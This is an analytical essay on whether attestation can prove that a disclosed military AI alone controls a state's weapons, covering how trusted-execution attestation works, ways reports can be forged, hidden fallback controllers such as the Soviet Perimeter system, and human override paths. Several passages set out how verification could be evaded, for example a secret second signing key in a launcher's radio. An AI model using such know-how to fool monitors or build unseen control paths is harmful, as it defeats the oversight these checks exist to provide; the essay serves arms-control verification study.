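# Proving that an attested military AI is the only system controlling a state's forces

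## What attestation proves and what exclusive control adds

Attestation lets someone check remotely which software a computer is running. Protected hardware inside the computer takes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs a short report containing it. Anyone who trusts the hardware's maker can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code they expected. Companies that rent cloud servers use attestation to check that the provider has not tampered with their programs.

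A state could in principle apply the same method to its armed forces. It would show a rival the code of the AI that decides when its weapons fire, then prove by attestation that the machine in its command post is running that code. No state has announced such an arrangement, so evidence for judging the idea has to come from commercial computer security, arms control and game theory.

Attestation would prove something only about a computer, but the rival is worried about missiles and drones, which might also take orders from a second, undisclosed computer or from an officer with a radio. Exclusive control means that orders can reach the forces only through the attested machine. Most of the difficulty is in proving this, because it is a claim about everything that can send orders to a weapon.

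### Why a state would show its code

States sometimes start wars because they fear what a rival will be able to do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the American case, in which adversaries might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, if they came to believe that AI would soon let the United States threaten their survival. A promise of restraint helps only if the adversaries believe it, and they have reasons not to. Private assurances are easy to make. Officials leave office, and those who stay can change their aims, perhaps especially when overwhelming power is within reach.

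Code has an advantage over a promise here because a rival's engineers can read it, and it stays the same until someone alters it, which an outsider may be able to detect. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a developer intends an AI to behave. They think even an easily circumvented version would send some signal. A version that reliably bound every American system would remove the option of aggression, but they think that isn't technically possible yet.

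Suppose a state's neighbor fears a surprise attack, and the state wants to calm that fear before it leads to war. The state hands the decision to fire to an AI that holds fire unless someone attacks the state's own territory, and it gives the neighbor the code. This code is the disclosed procedure, meaning the decision-making code that a state has shown to others and says governs its forces. The state making the commitment is the inspected state, and the neighbor, or an international body acting for it, is the verifier.

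Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar scheme, in which special hardware would let states verify that autonomous weapons are set for defense only. They count it among the most speculative ideas in their study and note that it is hard to say which strikes on an adversary's territory still qualify as defensive. The hold-fire rule is a little easier to state because it has a specific trigger, but someone would still have to define an attack on territory and decide whether a cyberattack on the power grid counts.

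Game theorists have studied an idealized version of the exchange. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when they both defect than when they both cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a variant, first studied by Tennenholtz in 2004, in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. One program, IsMeBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate and score 2 each, and a player who substitutes a different program scores lower because IsMeBot then defects. IsMeBot also defects if the other program differs only by a comment in the code.

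In the mathematics, the program that a player reads is by definition the program that plays. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) extends the idea to human institutions, such as companies that read each other's bylaws, and explicitly assumes that each side has full visibility into the other's "true operating procedures". Nothing guarantees this for an army, where the hold-fire code can be genuine and running without controlling the missiles.

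### How attestation works, step by step

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) lists current designs, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, each of which protects a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software). It also describes the usual division of roles, in which the protected environment is the attester, the party that checks its report is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the relying party. In the hold-fire example, the neighbor would probably want to be both the verifier and the relying party.

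Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, give the whole sequence for AMD's design, and the other makers' versions differ mostly in naming and low-level detail. It starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. A separate security processor on the chip builds the hash while the machine loads its code, one page of memory at a time. If d(n) is the running fingerprint after page n, and H is the hash function, then roughly

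d(n) = H( d(n−1), H(contents of page n), address, page type, permissions ).

Each step includes the previous result, so the final value depends on every byte, where each page sits in memory and the order of loading. Deleting the hold-fire condition, or changing one coordinate in the definition of the state's territory, would change the fingerprint.

The fingerprint covers only what the machine loads at launch: the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small initial set of files, and the startup settings. It leaves out files the machine later opens from disk and code it fetches over a network. This omission is serious for an AI because a neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a large weights file would ordinarily load after startup. The verifier would then learn which program opens the weights file but nothing about the weights. To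 cover them, the inspected state would have to extend the chain, so that the measured operating system checks a hash of the disk before reading from it. Asad and colleagues describe chains of this kind.

The verifier challenges the attested machine by sending a fresh random number, which the machine must place in a 64-byte field of its new report. Otherwise, the machine could pass off a signed report from last month as new. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses the same method to tie the fingerprint of an AI that scores grant applications to a number that the checking party has just chosen. The machine can also create a cryptographic key pair and put a hash of the public key in the field. The verifier then knows that messages with a matching signature, which could include orders to weapons, came from inside the protected environment.

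The security processor then signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long and contains the fingerprint, the challenge, the firmware versions and usually an identifier unique to the chip. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the chip, and a chain of certificates links that key to a root key that AMD holds.

Last, the verifier checks the certificates and the signature, and compares the report's contents with what it expected. A valid signature alone shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The verifier must also confirm that the machine's debugging mode is off, that its firmware is recent enough, and, most importantly, that the fingerprint matches. To know the right fingerprint, it has to compile the published code itself and get exactly the same bytes. Even a timestamp inserted by the compiler will prevent a match. *Kettle* (2026) describes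 an alternative in which the code is compiled inside a trusted execution environment, and the resulting proof ties the finished program to a particular version of the source. That proof does not establish that the source is free of backdoors.

### The owner of the machine is the suspect

Engineers designed this kind of attestation for cloud customers who distrust the provider's software and staff but trust the provider not to physically attack the chip. Asad and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks from the threats the design is meant to counter. In the military case, the inspected state owns the building, employs the guards and has its own laboratories, so the party with the strongest motive to forge a report also has physical access to the machine.

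Attestation reports can be forged. *Attestable Audit* (2026) cites the TEE.fail attack, whose inventors extracted the signing keys of current platforms by tapping the connection between processor and memory with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for code that the machine is not running. Asad and colleagues also mention that researchers recovered the root secret from an older generation of AMD chips using software alone. As a remedy, *Attestable Audit* proposes placing the hardware with a neutral third party, such as a cloud company whose data centers keep interested parties out. That makes sense for auditing a commercial product, but a general staff seems unlikely to leave its fire control with a neutral company during a war.

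A verifier that relies on AMD's certificates must also trust an American company, which American allies might do gladly but Washington's rivals may not want to do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using features built into chips to check compliance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor and that everything pass through both, with the device locking if their outputs disagree. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add a sealed enclosure that wipes the keys when someone tries to open it. They believe some version is feasible but expect a high standard of physical security to take several years of work.

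These are problems of engineering, and money and time may solve them. The deeper limitation would remain even if the hardware were perfect.

### Four claims, of which attestation supports two

Before the neighbor can relax, it needs to believe four things:

1. The code is the disclosed one.
2. It is running now, on this machine.
3. The machine's orders reach the weapons.
4. The weapons act on no other orders.

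Attestation, through a matching fingerprint, is good evidence that the code is the disclosed one, but it is no evidence that the code behaves as the inspected state says. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is trustworthy, and that a machine will accurately report the fingerprint of a backdoored program. The neighbor could check the behavior of a few pages of conventional software by reading them, but could not do this with a neural network. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal by AI systems an unsolved technical problem, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that methods for reading a network's internal workings do not yet give conclusive evidence. The neighbor does gain an exact copy to test, and assurance that the copy in the command post is the same.

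The fresh challenge supports the claim that the code is running now, but this evidence has limits. The fingerprint describes the machine at launch, so it would not reveal an intruder who got in later through a software flaw. Techniques for proving that a particular computation was executed would partly address this. Each report also covers only the moment when the machine answers. Aarne and Petrie note that a state taking part in verification alone could stop at any time and break its commitment. If the reports stopped during a crisis, other states might not know whether the state had withdrawn or a cable had been cut.

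The report identifies the machine only by its chip, which could be in the command post or in a demonstration room across the capital. Petrie and colleagues describe how a trusted device elsewhere could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. This usually narrows the location to a country, though a nearby device could locate the chip much more precisely. Even a chip that is certainly in the command post might not be connected to any aircraft.

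Attestation does little to support the third claim. Its protection ends at the edge of the processor package. The inspected state controls the cables, radios and relay stations beyond that, and whoever runs the host computer can hold back a message or shut the protected environment down. The attested machine can sign its orders so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and it can request signed receipts. But a receipt comes from electronics in the weapon, which the controller's report doesn't cover. The state could attest the weapon's own computer too, which would help, but the wiring between that computer and the motor or warhead would still be unverified. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even their far more ambitious hardware has little visibility into where its inputs come from or how anyone uses its outputs.

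The claim that the weapons act on no other orders is of a different kind, because it is a negative. Imagine that the inspected state has a second, hidden controller that will fire on command. The first controller's attestation report is the same, bit for bit, as it would be if the hidden one did not exist. In terms of probability, let p be the neighbor's estimate, before seeing the report, that a hidden controller exists. Bayes' rule gives the estimate afterward as

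p × P(report | hidden) / [ p × P(report | hidden) + (1 − p) × P(report | none) ].

The two conditional probabilities are equal, so they cancel and the answer is still p. If a neighbor's initial estimate was one in five, it is still one in five after a thousand flawless reports. The contents of the reports cannot change the estimate, though the state's willingness to offer attestation at all might move it a little in either direction.

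Researchers who study civilian AI agreements draw the same distinction. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from showing that no undeclared uses exist. Patell and Guest apply this distinction to American restraint, where adversaries would have to believe both that the AI systems they know of are safe and that there are no others. The logic is the same for military AI, but the problem is harder. Baker and colleagues deal with activities that occupy thousands of specialized chips for months, and their methods for accounting for large data centers would not find a second fire controller that could be a single computer in a truck, or no computer at all.

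Even together, the four claims would not establish who controls the information the AI receives. If someone forged a report of an attack on the state's territory, the hold-fire code would open fire while running exactly as written.

### Exclusive control and two weaker conditions

The following terms help state precisely what the third and fourth claims require. A control path is any route by which a person or machine can make a weapon act (a firing path) or stop it from acting (a blocking path). One route may be both, as a trigger with a safety catch is. The attested controller is the machine that attestation has shown to be running the disclosed procedure.

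Now take all the control paths to all the weapons that the commitment covers, and set aside those that run through the attested controller. Call what is left U. Exclusive control means that U is empty. Two weaker conditions allow U to have members:

- Full declaration of paths: other control paths exist, but the inspected state has declared every one of them and opened them to checking.
- Bounded residual control: undeclared paths may exist, but the force that they could command is demonstrably below a stated size, say twenty missiles out of a thousand.

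A full declaration works only if it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Checking its accuracy doesn't establish this, because inspectors might visit every listed site, find each one exactly as described, and still not know that an entry is missing. Even one omission can be serious, since the missing path may command the whole force. Bounded residual control is a more modest aim that doesn't require completeness, only a limit on how much of the force can be commanded outside the attested system. Such a limit may suit a neighbor that could survive a small surprise attack but not a large one, although its value depends on the strategic situation. The limit also needs a unit, such as warheads, which are closer to what the neighbor fears, or launchers, which are easier to count.

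Whether firing paths or blocking paths matter depends on the promise. The hold-fire commitment is a promise of restraint, so the neighbor cares about firing paths outside the controller. If a colonel can also stop the missiles from launching, that only helps the neighbor. If a state had instead promised automatic retaliation, a single undisclosed blocking path would let it back down, and an attacker who knew of the path might gamble on the state using it. Read strictly, exclusive control rules out both kinds of path, but the hold-fire commitment needs only a much less demanding version that rules out firing paths.

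### Four cases

Every computer has an operator who can cut its power, and Asad and colleagues state that no protected environment can guarantee its own availability against that person. U is therefore never empty, and no computer can have exclusive control in the strict sense. Whether this should worry the neighbor depends on what the weapons do when the controller stops sending orders. If they do nothing without a fresh order, the switch is a blocking path and the promise of restraint survives. If they fall back to local crews or another computer, cutting the power is the first step of a firing path, and a single technician can undo the whole commitment. The inspected state can declare the switch in one line, but it needs more than that to show how the weapons behave without the controller, because that behavior is a property of the weapons themselves.

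Whether a spare controller, boxed and unplugged in a warehouse, counts as a control path depends on how the weapons would respond if someone connected it. If they accept only orders signed with a key that exists nowhere except inside the attested controller, the spare is useless until technicians visit the weapons and install a new key. If the spare holds a copy of the key, it could command every weapon after an hour's drive to connect it. The state might declare the spare, load it with the same hold-fire code and attest that too, which would satisfy a requirement for full declaration. A bound on size works poorly here, because a working spare with the key commands either all of the force or none of it. Using separate keys for separate batteries would change that, but the state would have more keys to guard.

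The warehouse example also shows that the definitions are vague about time. Given a year and its own factories, a state can build a new control path to any weapon it owns. "Can" therefore has to mean within a stated period, sensibly one long enough for the verifier to notice and respond. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to integrate a trusted chip into a drone so that nobody could easily swap it for an unrestricted one once war begins, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult problem. Exclusive control may survive if the swap takes a month in a depot under observation, but not if it takes ten minutes in the field.

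If a general can telephone a crewed unit, the crew matters more than the telephone, because a crew with its hands on the launch controls is already a firing path, whoever calls. The state could declare the crewed stations and let inspectors visit them, but declaring every telephone, radio and motorcycle courier would be hopeless. Even if the crew normally waits for the attested controller's order to appear on a screen before pressing the button, exclusive control fails, because the button works just as well when the screen is blank. Exclusive control would require a lock between button and weapon that opens only on the controller's signed order. Bounded residual control fits this case better than the others, since crewed launchers are large, countable objects and each crew can fire only what it has. The crew is also a blocking path, because it may decline to press the button when the controller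 orders it to.

The drone with a manual mode is the most common case in practice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern AI weapons can operate anywhere from remote control to full autonomy. A loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, may switch between waiting for human authorization and acting on its own as the mission requires. A manual mode is an override, a control path by which people can replace or cancel the attested controller's decision. It is a firing path if the pilot can steer the drone and release its weapon, but only a blocking path, which doesn't affect the promise to hold fire, if the pilot can do no more than call the drone home. A declaration that each drone has a manual mode would be accurate in both cases, so the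 neighbor could not learn from it whether a pilot can fire the weapon.

A state could keep its promise and still have a human pilot fly the drone by sending the pilot's commands through the attested controller. The controller would pass on steering commands at any time, but weapon-release commands only when the hold-fire condition allows them. It would keep exclusive control over firing provided that the drone has no second receiver that accepts commands directly from the pilot.

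### How far present forces are from this

No single AI runs any country's forces, so most of these questions do not yet arise exactly as posed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled 26 examples of AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, using public information from 2019 to 2024. Seven are command-and-control tools, and five of those are American, each from a different developer. The list is a sample and somewhat dated, but it gives a fair picture of different offices buying different products for different jobs.

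The American plan for joining such systems together keeps people in charge of decisions. Fujimoto and Benz write that the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control rests on three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is mainly for the second, where it organizes and analyzes incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also calls for integrating nuclear command and communications. Progress has been uncertain enough that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment and measure how far it had come.

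The United States is still merging its military drone organizations, even though drones are where one might expect the most unity. A Pentagon memo of November 30, 2026 sets out a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations due by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command needs legislation, and it had no permanent commander when the memo went out. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

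A headquarters is an organization of people, with staff officers, telephones and subordinate units that have their own equipment. A state can therefore put every drone under one general without putting them all under one machine, and doing so doesn't change who controls its crewed ships, aircraft and missile batteries. A state that wanted to try the hold-fire commitment in the next few years would probably have to limit it to one type of weapon, such as a single class of uncrewed missile launcher, and tell its neighbor that the rest of its forces remain under human command.

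## Undisclosed parallel systems and hidden fallback controllers

Suppose a state applies the hold-fire commitment to one class of uncrewed missile launcher. The simplest way to cheat is to build a second, undisclosed computer that can command the same launchers. The second computer is a parallel controller if it can give orders while the attested controller is working, and a fallback controller if it stays inactive until the attested controller fails, is destroyed or is set aside.

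A parallel controller would let the state launch a surprise attack at any time. A fallback that activated only if the attested controller were destroyed would be much less threatening, because it could only strike back. But if the state can activate the fallback by cutting the attested controller's power, neighboring states are no safer than they would be with a parallel controller.

Parallel and fallback controllers leave different traces. A parallel controller needs a steady flow of current target data from radars and satellites, and technicians must attend to it at all hours. Its owners also need a rule for what a launcher does when it gets conflicting orders from the parallel and main controllers, and they would probably want to practice it. A fallback controller can stay silent for years with a tiny crew, listening only for a signal that the main controller is still working. Someone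 must still replace its aging parts and update its keys whenever the launchers' keys change. A realistic exercise is hard to hide, because it has to simulate the loss of the main controller and then show that the weapons obey the fallback. The Soviet Union ran such an exercise in 1984, and American sensors could observe it.

### Perimeter

Soviet commanders feared that an American surprise attack would kill the leadership and cut the lines to the missile fields before anyone could order retaliation. Their engineers designed Perimeter to get the order through anyway. Its main components are command rockets that, in flight, broadcast a launch order by radio to the nuclear missiles below.

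Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American missiles, described the system in the New York Times on October 8, 1993. The article (Blair, 1993, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and with American officials who corroborated key details. In Blair's account, a launch would proceed as follows:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message from its war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which the bunker otherwise lacks.
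2. Equipment at the bunker checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting.
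5. The nuclear missiles receive the signal and launch without any action by their local crews.

A small team at the bunker has to carry out some mechanical procedures, but Blair describes everything else as automatic.

On November 13, 1984, the general staff rehearsed the sequence with real missiles. It sent the message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket, a converted SS-20, from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18s in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

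American intelligence tracked both missiles, which the Soviets fired 40 minutes apart. Blair writes that the event seemed to be an unremarkable test, but gives no detail of what analysts concluded at the time. The claim that they missed its meaning therefore rests on a sentence in a newspaper article. It is still plausible, because the unusual part was the radio signal that launched the second missile, and the flights would have looked much the same if an officer in Kazakhstan had launched it by turning a key.

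The Americans watched this test from a distance and did not discover the control path behind it. The lesson is limited because they had no access to the silo and no particular reason to look for a command rocket. An inspector standing beside the SS-18 with a radio receiver, or an analyst who already suspected such a system, might have understood the test.

### Podvig's objection

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, holds that Perimeter is a communication system and that the Soviet Union never built the automatic doomsday machine people often confuse with it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on those forces, the original plan was close to Blair's version. Once someone switched on the command post, it would have launched the rockets by itself unless it received a stop order within a set time. The Soviets rejected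 this plan because they might have been unable to stop the process. In the system they deployed, according to the chapter, people at the central command center or a reserve center order the rockets to launch. They can do this without a direct command from the country's leader only if they have lost contact with the leader, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the leader authorized such a strike beforehand.

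Former Soviet officials contradict one another about whether the country's missile forces had an automatic trigger. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains records of a Pentagon contractor's interviews with many of them as the Cold War ended. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been in charge of the missile forces' control systems, said in December 1992 that an automatic system was in place. He said commanders would switch it on only in a crisis, after which light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told the same interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed that trigger, but that it "was never realized". According to the interview record, Surikov said the chief of the general staff had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, whom the chief trusted.

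Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees nevertheless believed the automatic trigger had entered service. An internal Communist Party document from 1985 supports Podvig. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the official who oversaw military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention, which would be odd if such a system were already on duty. The Independent reported that when Blair's article appeared, other specialists thought the claim unlikely but not impossible. The later evidence favors Podvig but doesn't settle the matter.

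The disagreement makes little difference to exclusive control. According to both Blair and Podvig's book, a command rocket can launch missiles from their silos without the local crews. This bypasses the ordinary chain of command, whether a sensor or a colonel starts it. If Podvig is right, Perimeter makes no decision, so it is a control path but not a controller. Under either account, a state that had promised exclusive control and kept such a system secret would have broken its promise.

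Perimeter shows that a large military organization can build a second system for controlling its most important weapons, test it with live missiles and keep it from the public for years. It is not evidence of how often states would break a promise to use only one control system, because the Soviet Union had made no such promise and built Perimeter to serve human commanders.

### Wartime reserve modes

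A second control path could be a setting in equipment that inspectors have already seen, so it might need no bunker or rockets of its own.

*JP 3-85*, the American military's joint doctrine on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, weapons and several other kinds of equipment. These modes help in war if they are "unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", but an enemy who knew of them in advance could exploit or neutralize them. For example, a radar might have frequencies that its crew never uses in peacetime, so that nobody builds a jammer for them.

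The definition concerns how equipment behaves and doesn't mention who may give it orders, so it is not evidence that American weapons have hidden controllers. But a launcher's radio could have a reserve mode in which it accepts orders on another frequency, signed with another key. Such a mode would leave almost none of the traces described above, because it would need no crew of its own and transmit nothing before a war, and engineers could test it on a bench in a shielded room.

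Wartime reserve modes also make it harder to interpret a state's refusal to allow an inspection. A state with no second controller may still forbid its neighbor to examine a launcher's radio, because the neighbor would learn how to jam it. A state hiding a second controller would also refuse, and could give the same reason.

### Why a prudent state might keep a secret fallback

Even a state that sincerely accepts the hold-fire rule might want a second controller. The argument that any prudent state would keep one in secret has four premises:

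1. The disclosed controller is a known target.
2. It may fail even if nobody attacks it.
3. The state's survival may depend on firing back, so it can't rely on one machine.
4. Hiding a second machine costs little.

The controller would be a target. The neighbor has read its code, can search that code for inputs that would keep it from firing, and may know which building it is in. If it is the only controller, destroying it would leave every launcher unable to fire. This gives the neighbor a reason to strike it early in a crisis, so a commitment meant to calm the neighbor could make an attack more attractive.

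This is a good reason to protect the controller or to have several, but states often protect command posts without hiding that they exist. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin announced a command post built to withstand a nuclear attack (*Putin Announces Nuclear Attack Proof Command Post*, The Moscow Times, 2020). In 1992 a Russian newspaper published the location of another, deep inside Yamantau Mountain in the Urals. A state without a suitable site could put several attested controllers on trucks and declare their number but not their locations.

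Any computer can fail, including a fallback. A RAND analysis carried by Russia Matters lists three routes to a mistaken nuclear launch, one of which is a false indication of attack from the "Dead Hand", the popular name for Perimeter. A fallback that runs a copy of the disclosed code will have the same flaws and may fail at the same moment as the main controller, but if it runs different code, the neighbor has never seen the rule that would govern the missiles after the main controller fails.

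### Always and never

The third premise, about survival, is the strongest, and nuclear planners have struggled with it for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver named their problem the always/never dilemma. Weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise, as War on the Rocks explains in *When the world's at stake*. Many measures that serve one aim endanger the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also prevents retaliation once the capital has been destroyed. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third aim, an unusually high degree of civilian control, which can make the other two harder to reconcile.

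A state that wants both exclusive control, a "never" measure, and a fallback controller, an "always" measure, faces a new form of Feaver's always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers observe that when authority is delegated to a commander who must be able to fire after losing contact with the president, that commander has to hold everything a valid order requires. The commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. A fallback controller raises the same problem. Launchers would have to accept its orders without confirmation from anywhere else, because it is meant to work when everything else may have been destroyed. Anyone who gained control of it could fire the whole force.

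According to Blair, the Soviets compromised by withholding part of the unlock codes from the radio bunker until the general staff sent them. This reduced the danger in peacetime, but the bunker would have been useless against an attack that came before the codes arrived. The arrangement also made switching the system on a serious step in a crisis. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis. Activating a fallback controller early would probably carry a similar risk, especially if the neighbor noticed the activation and did not understand it.

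The dilemma gives a state good reason to want more than one controller, but not necessarily to keep any of them secret. The state could build five, then attest and declare them all, as it could with a spare. Feaver and Geers note that disclosing some information about delegated authority helps deterrence, while disclosing too much helps an enemy defeat the system. By the same principle, a state could reveal the code and the number of machines but conceal their positions. This would give it most of the protection of a secret fallback, so the case for secrecy depends heavily on whether concealment is cheap.

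### What concealment costs

The hardware is easy to hide. Perimeter's equipment was far bulkier than a single computer, but it was still inconspicuous because its command rockets sat in the same kinds of silos and mobile launchers as ordinary missiles.

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes one correct and one mistaken American assessment of secret Soviet sites. In June 1986 the CIA worked out the purpose of a large radar near Krasnoyarsk and why the Soviets had built it where the treaty limiting missile defenses forbade it. The Pentagon, however, wrongly claimed in 1985 that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites. Moscow refused to let Americans see the laser site in 1987, after officials warned that visitors would realize how old the equipment was. American scientists got in two years later and found lasers comparable to industrial ones on sale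 in the West.

The radar was a big building whose shape and position revealed much of its function, and a fire controller has no such features. The laser site is more relevant to a state that wants to reassure a neighbor. Secrecy there let the Americans believe in a weapon that did not exist, and a neighbor that suspects a hidden controller may likewise imagine something more dangerous than the real machine.

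The people who build and run a secret system are harder to hide than its hardware. Perimeter's designers and operators talked to Blair, and Korobushin described the automatic version to an American contractor after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Almost nine years passed between the 1984 test and Blair's article, although the American officials who corroborated details must have learned something before it appeared. That record might encourage a state planning to cheat. The state might also notice that the secret came out within two years of the Soviet collapse, and that few governments can be sure of their own future. Historians can study only the secrets that have come out, so the known cases probably make concealment look harder than it is.

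A hidden fallback system is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each of n people who know the secret has an independent chance q of revealing it in any year, the chance that the secret lasts t years is (1 − q)^(nt). If q is one in a thousand, a secret shared by 50 people has about a 61 percent chance of lasting ten years, while one shared by 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance. These figures are invented, and real insiders are not independent, since a purge or a lost war may lead many of them to talk at once. But a fallback run by an AI could need far fewer people than Perimeter did, which would make it easier for a cheating state to hide.

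Insider testimony may not settle much. Korobushin and Surikov both had direct knowledge of the automatic trigger, yet their accounts of it contradict each other. A defector who had worked on a hidden AI controller might bring better evidence than testimony, such as a copy of the controller's signing key, which inspectors could test on a launcher.

A leader also has to consider who at home might seize the second system. Under the Soviet arrangement that Podvig's book describes, the leader could not order a first strike alone. The command system would release a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal, and without a real attack, the leader and the defense minister together had to order staff to generate that signal by hand. A secret fallback with its own complete codes could let one person get around such a check, whether that person was the leader or a general planning a coup. Because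 few officials would know the fallback existed, few could notice its misuse. This danger is inferred from how such systems work, and the Perimeter record does not show how likely it is. Still, a leader who fears the army more than a neighboring state might decide against a fallback for this reason alone.

Finally, the state has to trust its hidden equipment to work the first time, in the middle of a war. The Soviets launched two real missiles to test theirs. They also had to keep replacing the command rockets, moving from converted SS-17s and SS-20s to converted SS-25s, and a later Russian news report, translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, describes a further modernization. An AI controller could do most of its practice in simulation, but a simulation doesn't show that a real launcher will accept its orders. If the neighbor already had sensors at the launchers, a live test would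 be far riskier than it was in 1984.

These costs are highest for a complete second command system with a site, a staff and regular exercises, and much lower for a second key stored in the launcher's radio. A few engineers could install and test the key at the factory, and the state could wait until a crisis began to build the computer that uses it.

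## Human and legacy override paths

Even if a state scrapped every spare computer it owned, its attested AI would not have exclusive control of its forces, because people could still fire weapons without it. An officer can telephone a launch crew, a technician can open a launcher and work its electronics by hand, and an old radio may still accept commands years after anyone last sent one. States have good reasons to keep most of these paths. Their forces must keep working when equipment fails, and several governments have said that humans must be able to step in when an AI goes wrong.

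### Why attestation cannot cover a crew

Attestation works because a computer's behavior starts from stored code, which hardware can measure. A missile crew has nothing comparable that can be measured. The neighbor can read the crews' rules, watch their exercises and perhaps interview them, but it will learn only what they do on an ordinary day. It needs to know what they would do if a general called to say that the attested controller had failed and the country was under attack.

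Military law would probably favor a general who bypassed the AI and told a crew to fire. Soldiers normally have to obey their superiors' lawful orders, and installing an AI doesn't take away a general's authority. The state could make any spoken order to fire illegal and train its crews to refuse one. Crews would then be more likely to refuse, but the state could repeal the law, and a general could lie to crews about it.

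Even good discipline falls well short of exclusive control. Suppose a state has 40 crews, each with a 90 percent chance of refusing the general. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 refuse is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent, and on average four crews fire. But the crews would all hear the same story from the same general, and if it is convincing, all 40 might fire. Any bound on residual control therefore has to cover every crewed launcher, not just the average of four, which a neighbor might accept if it could survive four missiles.

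### American pre-delegation

From the 1950s the United States had a second procedure for using nuclear weapons, called pre-delegation, which needed no special machinery. Under pre-delegation, a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) showed that President Eisenhower had approved such instructions in late 1959 so that top commanders could respond quickly.

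The internal *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956, included in The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents on nuclear command, already left both the use of nuclear weapons and any advance authorization to the president. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with instructions for defending American territory against air attack, and soon supported broader ones for other kinds of attack. A draft of February 1957, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary. They also had to report to the president immediately after using the weapons, when he could no longer veto their use.

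The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote instructions for individual commanders, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published two sets with many deletions. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* was for the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. Its two conditions were that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, as confirmed through procedures the president had approved, and that nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors removed the rest of the memorandum's sentence, which presumably stated what the commander could then do.

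The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required a confirmed attack. The Atlantic commander had to respect agreements with allies when using nuclear weapons from their territory, and had to warn crewed forces that a recall order might come before they reached their targets. These crews were therefore part of both a firing path and a blocking path, since a spoken order over the radio could turn them back.

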